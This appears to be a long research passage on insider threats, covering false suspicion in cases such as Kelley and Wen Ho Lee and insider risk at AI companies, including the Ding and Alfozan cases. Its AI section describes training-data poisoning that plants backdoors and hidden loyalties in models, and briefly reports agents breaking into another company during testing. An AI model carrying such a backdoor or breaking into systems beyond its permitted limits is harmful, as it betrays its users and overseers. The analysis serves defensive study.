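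Organisations already use such tools on real staff but publish little about the results. *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), published by INSA, an association whose members include contractors to intelligence agencies, describes uses in finance, government and private companies. It recommends that people check the software's output but gives no detection or false alarm rates. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to report both the sensitivity and the false positive rate of a language-model detector on real hostile insiders. For now, the clearest benefit may be speed. If a model gathered the relevant records for each of the 1,250 false alerts, the analyst might need 20 minutes per alert instead of two hours, but she would still have to clear 1,250 innocent people.

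### Acts, preparations and empty logs

Motive is difficult to judge from behaviour on a computer system, according to a University of Maryland review (2017). If an engineer copies 900 files, the log looks the same whether she is making a backup, taking samples of her work to a new job or stealing designs for a competitor.

Logs are more informative when an attack takes preparation. In 27 percent of the sabotage cases, the saboteur took technical steps to set up the attack, such as testing malicious code or installing a hidden way into the network. Loyal staff seldom do these things, so a company that looked for them might catch someone before the damage. Most victims noticed only when data looked wrong or a system failed. System logs helped identify 70 percent of the culprits, but too late to prevent the attack. More than half of the saboteurs had already left the organisation, so closing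 old accounts and changing shared passwords could have prevented some attacks without judging anyone's intentions.

Records help only if someone reads them. While spying from inside the FBI, Robert Hanssen repeatedly searched the bureau's case database for his own name and address to see whether anyone was investigating him. Few loyal employees would do this repeatedly, and the database logged the searches, but nobody checked the logs. A simple rule that flagged such searches might have been more useful than a general measure of unusual behaviour.

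Some thefts involve little or no use of a computer. Jaros and colleagues found that 73 percent of the people in their study of stolen defence material did not use technology to get it out. Most often they hid it in a bag or their clothes, and eleven memorised information and passed it on later. Many of these cases are decades old, but the methods still work. Prosecutors alleged that a Defense Intelligence Agency specialist charged in 2025 copied secrets by hand onto a notepad at his desk and carried the pages out. The FBI was already investigating him because of a tip about an email he had sent to a foreign government.

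Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba at the same agency, seldom needed to take documents because she memorised what she read at work and typed it up at home. A complete log of her office computer would mostly have shown her reading reports about Cuba, which was part of her job as an analyst.

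## What happens to innocent people under suspicion?

Most innocent people who trigger an alert or fail a test suffer little for it. An analyst closes the case, or an investigator accepts their explanation. But sometimes investigators remain convinced for years that an innocent person is a spy. The CIA, the FBI and the US Energy Department have all made this mistake, and later reviews explain how their staff reasoned.

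### Angleton's search inside the CIA

James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974. He had good reason to fear infiltration, since his friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, had turned out to be a Soviet agent. In December 1961 a KGB officer named Anatoliy Golitsyn defected and said the KGB had an agent in the CIA. He said the man had worked in Germany, was code-named Sasha and had a surname beginning with K.

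Investigators suspected Peter Karlow, a CIA officer who had worked in Germany and whose family name had once been Klibanski. They found no proof, but the CIA forced him out in 1963. The investigation then spread to other officers, some of whom lost promotions or postings without learning why.

Golitsyn had also warned that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him, so anyone who contradicted him seemed to confirm the warning. Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, defected in 1964 and did contradict him. The CIA locked Nosenko up for more than three years. He never confessed to being a plant, and the CIA eventually accepted him as genuine.

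Royden (2011) writes in *A Fixation on Moles* that Angleton became convinced that the KGB had agents high in the CIA and was using them to feed the agency false sources. Many officers in the CIA's Soviet division began "mirror reading", taking a suspect source's reports to mean the opposite of what they said. An internal CIA study found that this impeded the recruitment of new sources. Officers also distrusted information they could have confirmed, because they considered its source tainted.

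Angleton's search had not found a single Soviet agent among the CIA's staff officers when the agency's director forced him out in December 1974. By then, one of his subordinates had used similar reasoning to argue that Angleton himself was the Soviet agent. In 1980 Congress allowed the CIA to compensate officers whose careers the search had damaged, and Karlow later received nearly $500,000. The CIA came to believe that Sasha was Igor Orlov, a minor contract agent in Germany who had once used the name Kopatzky. Orlov denied it, and prosecutors never charged him.

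### Brian Kelley and the wrong agency

The FBI's search for a Russian spy in the 1990s began with better evidence. Someone was clearly betraying American operations, and the arrest of Aldrich Ames in 1994 did not account for all the losses. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), the FBI decided early on that the spy worked at the CIA. It never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although some of its information suggested that the spy worked at the FBI.

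The FBI suspected Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who had helped expose Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow. Someone had warned the Russians about the Bloch investigation. Kelley told CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* that only about seven people at the CIA knew of it, and that investigators had eliminated everyone but him. He also seemed to know more than anyone else about several other compromised cases, and he lived near a park that Russian intelligence officers used. Elimination works only when the list of suspects is complete, and this one left out the actual spy, Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who lived even closer to the park.

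Investigators searched Kelley's house, tapped his phones and gave him a polygraph test under a pretext, which he passed. They then sent a man posing as a Russian to his door to offer him help fleeing the country. Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning. His lawyer says the investigators concluded that he was an "ice man" who could beat the polygraph and had seen through the trick. In August 1999 they confronted him with a map of his jogging routes, which they thought showed where he left documents for the Russians.

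About eight of the roughly 25 investigators believed Kelley, according to CBS News. The inspector general found that several senior FBI managers also had serious doubts, yet the FBI sent prosecutors a 70-page report that left out these doubts and weaknesses in the evidence. In 2000 the FBI obtained a recording of the spy talking to a Russian handler. The voice wasn't Kelley's, so some investigators suggested that he had used an intermediary. Then a colleague recognised the voice as Hanssen's.

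Kelley spent about 18 months suspended on full pay, and investigators told his friends, sisters and daughters that he was a Russian agent. The FBI apologised five months after Hanssen's arrest, under pressure from Congress, according to The Washington Times (2011). Kelley returned to the CIA and worked there until 2006.

The mistake also harmed security. In spring 1999 Hanssen came across the investigation in the FBI's case database and learned the suspect's name within a day. The inspector general concluded that he resumed spying that year, after a long break, partly to warn the Russians and "save" the suspect and partly because he needed money. He then betrayed two FBI sources in Russian intelligence and disclosed the names of other people under investigation.

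David Szady, who ran the investigation, told CBS News that the leads had pointed to the CIA. He also reasonably argued that Hanssen's known behaviour, such as hacking into a computer, would not by itself have marked him as a spy. The inspector general also thought the initial choice of Kelley was understandable, and mainly criticised the FBI for not reconsidering it when years of investigation produced no conclusive evidence.

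### Wen Ho Lee

In 1995 a panel of scientists concluded that China had obtained some classified information about American nuclear weapons. Suspicion centred on the W-88, a warhead designed at Los Alamos. The Energy Department then told the FBI that the most logical suspects were Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the laboratory, and his wife Sylvia. The government had grounds to look at Lee, because in 1994 it had received credible information that he had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes.

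The Energy Department overstated its case against Wen Ho Lee. Fox News' *Report Energy Department Duped FBI on Wen Ho Lee* quotes the department's claim that Lee was the only person with "opportunity, motivation and legitimate access". But documents with similar information about the warhead had gone to hundreds of addresses in the government, the armed forces and their contractors. The Attorney General's Review Team, led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows, found that the department had made significant misrepresentations and that the FBI had never properly checked how the department chose the Lees as suspects.

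In December 1998 contractors gave Lee a polygraph test and reported that he had passed. The FBI nearly ended its investigation, but both the Energy Department's polygraph manager and the FBI later rejected the contractors' interpretation of the results. In March 1999 FBI agents interrogated Lee, aiming to leave him "in despair", and made threatening references to electrocution.

Lee consented to a search of his office, which led investigators to discover unexpectedly that he had copied more than 800 megabytes of nuclear weapons data to an open computer network and onto portable tapes. They never found some of the tapes. The government charged him with 59 counts of mishandling this material, but not with giving it to anyone. It kept him in solitary confinement after warning that he could endanger the country by communicating with the outside world. After 278 days he pleaded guilty to one count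 and went free. The judge said that the executive branch had led him astray, and he apologised to Lee.

Lee had seriously broken security rules, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) says he also repeatedly lied to investigators. But nobody proved that he had given China the warhead design. In 2006 the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks that identified him as a suspect.

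The investigation failed even by the standards of those who thought Lee was dangerous. The FBI focused on the warhead and did not search his computer files for years, though it could have. Because the FBI did not want to alert him, he kept his access to secrets, and he made another tape in 1997. The government did not begin a new inquiry into how China had obtained the warhead information until 1999.

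### Why the evidence did not clear them

In each case, investigators started with a description that could have fitted many people: an officer with a certain initial who had worked in Germany, someone with access to compromised cases, or a weapons scientist with Chinese contacts. They compared the description with only some of the people it might fit, then treated the best match as the culprit. FBI investigators were particularly confident that Kelley was guilty because they thought an objective and scientific process had identified him.

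Naming a suspect early can distort judgement. In a 2009 experiment by the legal scholar Barbara O'Brien, people read a police file, and some had to name a suspect halfway through. Those people interpreted later evidence as more incriminating than the others did. The effect largely disappeared among people who also had to explain why their suspect might be innocent.

Kelley's investigators even treated results in his favour as evidence against him. Suppose they had initially thought him equally likely to be guilty or innocent. With the optimistic polygraph error rates used earlier, 84 percent of innocent people and 20 percent of spies pass, so his pass should have lowered the chance of guilt from 50 to 19 percent. Suppose also that 95 percent of innocent officers would report a stranger who offered them an escape to Russia, while half of spies would do so because they suspected a trap. His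 report should then have lowered the chance of guilt further, to 11 percent.

The investigators' suspicion that Kelley was a good liar was not absurd, because Ames had passed polygraphs while spying. A pass is only moderate evidence of innocence, and the FBI was wrong to relax so much when Lee seemed to pass. But if failing the test would have counted against Kelley, passing it had to count at least somewhat in his favour.

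### Who bears the burden

The Attorney General's Review Team and the Senate Judiciary Committee both rejected claims that investigators had chosen Lee because of his ethnicity. Gehrke (2001) noted in *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review* that others in government had asserted that they did. One of them was Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos.

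It is hard to tell how often vetting is biased. US agencies don't appear to publish clearance decisions by race or national origin, so outsiders can't check whether people with similar histories get the same result. The State Department used to restrict some diplomats from working on countries where they had family or other ties, and Asian American staff complained that this fell heavily on them. The department stopped imposing these restrictions as a condition of clearances in 2023.

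In a 2018 study of people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015, the lawyer Andrew Kim found that 22 percent of the Asian defendants were never convicted of spying or any other serious crime, compared with 11 percent of other defendants. He inferred ethnicity from names, and the cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap suggests bias but doesn't prove it.

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat economic espionage and theft of research. By December 2021, journalists at *MIT Technology Review* had counted 77 cases against 148 people, about 130 of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Another common type, with 23 cases, mostly involved academics accused of hiding ties to Chinese institutions.

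Forty of the 148 had pleaded guilty or been convicted, and 95 still faced charges, many of them abroad and out of reach. Critics often cite a conviction rate of about a quarter, which includes those pending cases in the total. Of the 53 people whose cases had ended, three quarters had been convicted, still fewer than the roughly nine in ten usual in federal courts. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was among those who went free. FBI agents watched him for nearly two years without finding evidence of spying, and prosecutors then charged him with concealing his work for a Chinese university. A judge acquitted him in 2021.

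The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022. The official responsible said he had seen no sign that bias had motivated prosecutors, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted around that time, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent said they had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group distributed the survey, so worried scientists may have been more likely to answer.

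Similar cases arose before the initiative. HSToday's *Four Reasons Why It Will Be Harder to Catch the Next Insider* describes Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist whom prosecutors charged in 2014 over access to information about dams, and Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist arrested in 2015 for allegedly sharing technology with China. Prosecutors dropped both cases, but Chen's agency still considered her untrustworthy and fired her. The article argues that vague warning signs encourage such errors, and that people are more likely to misread and to report colleagues they dislike.

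### Foreign ties and nationality

Investigators have sound security reasons to ask about foreign ties. Some governments pressure their citizens by threatening their relatives, and intelligence officers often approach people who share their language or background. The Justice Department said about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit China. An investigator who ignored an engineer's close contact with a Chinese official would be careless.

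Nationality is a much cruder measure of risk than a specific family tie. If an agency knows that someone has a brother in a hostile state's army, it can assess that danger and perhaps keep the person off related projects. It can't tell an official's son from a refugee who hates the regime by birthplace alone. Foreign intelligence services also recruit outside their diasporas. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer convicted in 2018 of spying for China, was a white American with heavy debts.

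Naturalised citizens were a small minority of the spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied. An agency that concentrated its suspicion on staff born abroad would therefore probably miss most of its spies, and might lose people whose languages and knowledge it needs.

### Whistleblowers and dissenters

An employee who wants to expose wrongdoing can look very much like a hostile insider. For example, an engineer who discovers that her company has falsified safety tests might complain angrily about management to a friend. She might search for test results from projects she doesn't work on, copy them late at night and tell nobody at work because her managers may be responsible. Monitoring software would detect unusual downloads by a disgruntled employee, and an assessment using the critical pathway model would add a stressor and a concerning behaviour.

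Thomas Drake, an executive at the US National Security Agency, believed that one of its surveillance programmes was wasteful and illegal. He complained to his superiors, the Pentagon's inspector general and congressional staff, and later spoke to a newspaper reporter. FBI agents searched his home in 2007. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten offences, including five under the Espionage Act, but the case collapsed and he pleaded guilty to misusing a computer, a minor offence.

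Investigators can often tell a whistleblower from a thief by looking at what the person takes and who receives it. A whistleblower usually collects documents about a particular wrong and gives them to a lawyer, a regulator or an inspector general. Someone who steals designs for a competitor has no reason to contact a regulator. These signs don't resolve every case. Edward Snowden said he was exposing wrongdoing, but he took far more than he needed to show it and gave it to journalists rather than to an official body.

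Treating dissent as a warning sign can weaken security. Employees who fear that a complaint will make them suspects may stop reporting dangerous mistakes, or take their evidence straight to the press. Managers can also use a security inquiry to silence a critic. A 2012 presidential directive forbids US agencies to revoke clearances in retaliation for lawful disclosures, but an employee may struggle to prove that the agency was retaliating.

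### Can suspicion create the harm it seeks?

Lang describes an unspoken bargain in which employees offer effort and loyalty in return for fair treatment. When they think the employer has broken it, most of those who react work less or leave, but a few may do serious harm. If this is right, a harsh security programme could create some of the resentment it is meant to detect.

CERT's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore and colleagues, 2016) examined perceived organisational support, which is how far employees believe their employer values their work, treats them fairly and cares about their wellbeing. The researchers surveyed a small group of organisations and found less deliberate misconduct by insiders where this support was higher. They recommended fair treatment, help for struggling staff and good communication alongside monitoring and punishment.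 But the survey can't establish which came first, because an employer that suffers more misconduct may respond by treating everyone more harshly.

Experiments on monitoring provide better evidence of cause. Thiel and colleagues gave about 200 American employees tasks on which they could cheat, and told half that they were being monitored electronically. The monitored group cheated more. The researchers concluded that monitoring made people feel less responsible for their conduct, and that this effect was weaker when people thought they were treated fairly.

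The average effect of workplace monitoring seems small. Siegel, König and Lazar pooled 70 samples in 2022 and found correlations of 0.09 between electronic monitoring and harmful conduct, 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction. But when 392 American restaurants installed software that detected theft by staff, identifiable theft fell by about 22 percent. None of these studies measured espionage or sabotage, so nobody knows whether monitoring prevents more of either than it provokes. Still, the evidence gives employers a reason to monitor openly, limit what they collect and explain why they need it.

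### Safeguards

Independent review could have helped Kelley most. The inspector general recommended that Justice Department lawyers participate fully in a counterintelligence case once investigators focus on one suspect, and that senior officials from the CIA and other agencies rotate through a post in the FBI's counterespionage section. The inspector general also told FBI supervisors to make sure prosecutors learn the weaknesses of a case. Reviewers need access to the original evidence because investigators who are convinced of a suspect's guilt may leave contrary evidence out of their summaries. O'Brien's experiment suggests that investigators should also have to write down the best case for the suspect's innocence and, before each test, what result would make them less suspicious.

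People can correct errors only if they know what they are accused of. A US employee facing the loss of a clearance normally receives a written statement of reasons, can see much of the evidence, and can reply and appeal. But agencies can withhold secret evidence and suspend access for months before they give any reasons. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that a federal employment appeals board could not review the merits of a clearance decision, and courts have mostly declined to review such decisions since. In Britain, staff and contractors who lose a clearance can appeal to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, a body outside the agencies, but job applicants can't.

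Telling people they are under suspicion can warn a real spy, who may then flee or destroy evidence, so investigators have good reason to work secretly at first. An agency could require investigators to persuade an outside reviewer every few months that secrecy is still necessary, so that an innocent person doesn't remain a secret suspect for years.

A single warning sign should lead only to a proportionate check. Lang points out that a colleague with slurred speech may be drunk, or may be diabetic and have low blood sugar, and that someone who opens files outside their job may be stealing information or may just be enthusiastic. He recommends that a team including a psychologist and personnel staff follow up quickly, and that the flag be removed promptly if the person poses no threat. US clearance rules already forbid agencies to act against someone solely because of an examiner's reading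 of a polygraph chart.

The Navy's treatment of Daniel King, a petty officer who worked with secret codes, shows why such a rule also has to cover what happens after the test. After a routine polygraph in 1999 gave an unclear result, investigators questioned him for weeks. He signed a confession at 3.30 in the morning after one 19-hour session, and later withdrew it. The Navy held him for about 500 days and released him without a trial. Nobody had punished him for the polygraph result alone, but it led to the interrogation that produced the confession, and the confession kept him in custody.

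## What harmful intentions could AI company staff hold, and what has happened so far?

Intelligence agencies mainly fear that an insider will pass secrets to someone else. Frontier AI companies share that fear, but some of their staff can also change the behavior of a product used by millions of people, or direct a model more capable than any available to the public.

### Who has privileged access

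The engineers who run the computers used to train and serve a company's models can often copy the weights. Researchers who collect training data or write training code can change what a model learns. Other staff maintain the safeguards, such as software that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack, and can switch them off for testing. Managers who approve a release rely on test results from people who could falsify or withhold them. Many ordinary employees can also use the most capable models before release, because the companies use them for their own research and programming.

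Some AI company staff can access more than their jobs require. A Reuters investigation, carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV in November 2026, drew partly on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

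People without computer access can also pose a threat. OpenAI tells staff to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has recruited the kitchen or cleaning staff, according to Mint, an Indian newspaper that republished a *Wall Street Journal* report. A whiteboard can hold a valuable secret because many training methods are short enough to write down or memorise. A former White House cyber official said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that a thief can use stolen AI code quite quickly, whereas someone who steals a chip design still has to build the chip.

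### Five intentions

The table sets out the main ways that staff might intend to misuse this access.

| Intention | What others might notice | Innocent reason for the same behaviour | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft for a state or rival | Large transfers, interest in unrelated projects, hidden outside work | A backup, a new assignment, personal notes | Espionage and trade secret theft |
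| Sabotage | Training runs that fail, unexplained changes to code or data | An ordinary bug | Sabotage by aggrieved system administrators |
| Planting a hidden loyalty in a model | Small additions to training data, attempts to avoid a review | Routine data work, impatience | None close |
| Private misuse of an internal model | Heavy use at odd hours, safeguards switched off | Research or safety testing | Officials who search confidential databases for private reasons |
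| Disclosure on grounds of conscience | Complaints, copying of safety documents, contact with reporters | Doing a safety job properly | Whistleblowing and political leaks |

Theft is the most familiar of these intentions. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users connected with critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A case involving model weights instead of user records would look mostly the same.

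There has already been at least one reported case of sabotage. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a model's training, and it later sued him for eight million yuan (about $1.1 million). The company said its commercial models were unaffected. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so colleagues may spend weeks looking for a bug before they suspect sabotage.

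A hidden loyalty in a model is harder to compare with past espionage. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish degrading a model from subverting it so that it serves an attacker. The crudest subversion is a general political bias, which ordinary testing should reveal fairly easily. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A sophisticated secret loyalty would need no trigger, because the model would pursue the attacker's interests in any situation. Banerjee and Aarne thought that existing models lacked the awareness and agency for this, but that models might soon acquire them.

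Tampering with training data may be the likeliest way for an insider to give a model a hidden allegiance, and the insider might not have to add much. In research by Anthropic and others, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. For the largest model, that was about 0.00016 percent of the training data. However, the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, and nobody has shown that so few documents could create a lasting and well-hidden allegiance.

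If an engineer did plant a hidden change in a model, they could resign the next day and every copy of the altered model would still carry it, whereas a spy has to keep stealing and risks being caught each time. So investigators might learn more by testing the model than by watching the staff.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process, but did not name the person or explain the motive. The incident gives some idea of what clumsy tampering by an insider might look like. Users noticed within hours because the remarks were so out of place, but a careful insider would avoid such obvious results.

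Government staff's misuse of surveillance systems is a partial precedent for private misuse of a model. In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency listed 12 cases of deliberate misuse by staff over the previous decade, several of which involved looking up romantic partners. A capable model could do much more for its user than a database can. NDTV reports that three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI said they used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reach some internal systems. They were outsiders, and OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings. An employee with an unreleased model and no safeguards might be able to break into a bank's systems or a personal enemy's accounts.

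The employee could also blame the model for an attack. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. After an incident like that, investigators could no longer assume that a person had ordered every attack that came from a company's systems, so they would need reliable records of who gave which instructions.

People who disclose information on grounds of conscience may help a company even if they break its rules, and the same employee can both warn the board about spies and share documents improperly. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company. He shared it with some board members after a hacker had taken details about the GPT-4 model. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He later said the company had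 told him the memo was part of the reason, while OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

### Linwei Ding at Google

The case of Linwei Ding is the best documented because it went to trial. Google hired Ding, a Chinese-born software engineer, in 2019 to work on the systems that coordinate thousands of AI chips, and his job gave him access to confidential designs. In August 2020, he began talking to a recruiter in China, who introduced him to six companies without much success, according to The Wire China. In May 2022, he spoke to the chairman of a Beijing start-up, Rongshu, which soon offered him the post of chief technology officer.

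Ding also began uploading Google's files to a personal account that month. He copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded those. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) says this method helped him avoid immediate detection, although Google logged employees' file transfers and had software to detect leaks. By spring 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,200 documents, about 14,000 pages. He then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, without telling Google.

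Google did not notice Ding's uploads until December 2023, when he uploaded another 66 files. Some contained information about colleagues, so the security team wondered whether he was planning to leave and recruit them. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video at 9 a.m. California time, which was 1 a.m. in China, where Ding was. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and Ding seemed slightly dishevelled. Fuller closed the case after Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one, and signed a statement that he had deleted Google's confidential material.

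Three weeks later, someone told Google that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Google then searched his full network history and found the earlier uploads. It also reviewed security footage, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. Ding had kept his access during those three weeks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means he did so after signing the statement.

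Ding left many signs, but most of them were on WeChat or in Beijing, where Google couldn't see them. A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, since his first known contact with the recruiter came after he joined. The best evidence was in Google's own logs for 19 months. If Fuller had first checked what else Ding had uploaded, he would not have needed to judge whether Ding was lying. This is easier to say in hindsight, but Ding had just sent 66 files to a personal account, which was a reason to search his history even though a security team can't search every departing employee's.

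In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that prosecutors did not have to show that a foreign government sponsored the theft or that Ding had given it the secrets, but the espionage convictions were later set aside.

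Prosecutors pointed to Ding's pitches to investors and his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he said he wanted to help China match the world's best computing infrastructure. The pitches and application dated from late 2023, months after most of the uploads. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Judge Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer from them what Ding had wanted in the spring. In August he acquitted Ding of espionage. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the evidence suggested only that Ding had later developed an intention to make money from the Chinese government.

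Ding's lawyers argued that he had taken personal notes to remember his work, as many engineers do. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone. But the judge found overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and his company, and the theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, more than the zero to six months suggested by the sentencing guidelines, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with the case.

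The espionage ruling shows how hard it can be to establish an insider's intentions. The court had Ding's private messages, his business plans and nearly two weeks of testimony, yet the judge could not conclude that he had intended to help the Chinese state when he took the files. A company doesn't have to meet the criminal standard of proof before it suspends someone's access, and unauthorised copying is enough reason to do so even if the company doesn't know whom the person hoped to benefit.

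### Leaving for a rival

AI researchers often change employers, so companies also worry about what people take with them. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about Grok after selling about $7 million of company shares and accepting a job at OpenAI. According to the complaint, xAI found the copying a few weeks later in a routine review of security logs, and Li then admitted it. The claims do not appear to have gone to trial.

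xAI sued OpenAI as well, accusing it of hiring several employees to obtain secrets. OpenAI denied this, and in February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint while allowing xAI to revise it. The allegation that an engineer copied files says little about whether his next employer asked him to.

If xAI's account is right, Li's intention would have been hard to detect before he copied anything. Many loyal employees at fast-growing companies also sell shares and accept other jobs, although doing both might look suspicious afterwards. The people involved can also be unsure where using their experience ends and theft begins. When Rongshu's chairman asked Ding whether Google's internal documents were confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. Many engineers understand their obligations in roughly this way, although that doesn't excuse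 copying the documents.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone behind a television in a conference room at its San Francisco offices. Someone had wrapped the board in toilet paper and plugged it into the television. The company used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). OpenAI said it had used its own AI product to help identify the person responsible, and it referred the matter to the FBI.

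Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with illegally using a device to intercept conversations. They allege he asked AI chatbots how to build a continuous recorder, make it respond to speech and encrypt its memory card. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, and the allegations remain unproven.

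Prosecutors have suggested a link to Saudi Arabia but have not included it in the charges. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to the kingdom and to learn which of them would probably meet Saudi ministers, and he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. Prosecutors also say that he had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby, and that a member of the Saudi military later paid for his wife and son to leave.

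His lawyers dispute what this means. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, a lawyer said the military man was the wife's brother-in-law, and that she had left because of a visa problem and planned to return. Another statement called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors had not charged Alfozan with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

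On 24 November a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, although prosecutors objected that he might flee. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports the defence's claim that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence for either the trade secret theory or the foreign agent theory. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete. At the end of November Alfozan was awaiting a trial expected in January 2027, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

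The alleged conduct came to light because of the device, and nothing in the public record indicates that anyone had doubted Alfozan's intentions beforehand. If the prosecutors are right about his searches, those searches were an earlier but weak sign. A Saudi engineer who hoped to work in his own country's technology industry, as Alfozan had said he did, might well be curious about his employer's dealings there. The chatbot questions would be stronger evidence, though people build voice recorders as a hobby.

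Even if a jury finds that he planted the device, his purpose could remain uncertain. A person might record executives for a foreign government or a future employer, to advance his career, or to expose something he thought was wrong. OpenAI could remove the microphone and dismiss the person responsible without knowing the motive.

### What the companies do about insiders

According to the indictment, Google's protections included guards, badge readers, two-factor logins and limits on who could see the most sensitive designs. Google also automatically restricted network access for employees who travelled to certain countries, including China. One system compared the location of each login with that of the employee's last badge scan and alerted the security team if they didn't match. The indictment mentions no such alert about Ding. The protections may have deterred other people, or caught them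 without publicity, so his case doesn't show that they were useless.

OpenAI tightened its controls in 2025 after complaining that Chinese rivals had targeted it. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, relays a *Financial Times* report that the company had introduced "information tenting", in which only approved staff could see or discuss certain projects. OpenAI also installed fingerprint readers and required approval before its computers could connect to the outside internet.

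Some measures apply specifically to model weights. OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that staff needed approval from more than one person to access the storage that held them, and that this permission expired. In May 2025 Anthropic described similar two-person authorisation, along with limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Weights are large files, so such a limit can make theft slow enough to notice. At ten gigabytes a day, for example, a one-terabyte file would take 100 days to copy. The limit does much less to protect a secret that fits in a PDF or a conversation. Anthropic also acknowledged, in the policy then in force, that its security standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

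Training focuses on outsiders who might approach staff. Mint describes one scenario that OpenAI presents to employees, in which a friendly parent at a playground asks about their work and turns out to be a spy. The company also warns them about offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafés and agents who use romance or sex, and tells them not to wear its logo outside the office. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. Such training could help honest employees recognise an approach, but most employees in MITRE's recruiter experiment did not report one. The training also does nothing about employees who would welcome an offer.

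OpenAI says that its security team includes people with experience of insider risk. None of the big AI companies appears to publish how many staff its insider-risk team investigates, or how many of them turn out to be hostile or innocent. Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, told the *Wall Street Journal* that "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but the article gives no evidence for that ratio. Even if he is right, hostile staff would still be rare enough that a screening test would flag mostly innocent people.

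The warnings Reuters reported in November 2026 concern more basic weaknesses. Some staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Besides the shared code repository, the people who spoke to Reuters described research notes on GitHub and the workplace messaging service Slack. Three of them said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, which employees often modified for their own work. Reuters did not name them, and critics who have left may not know about recent improvements.

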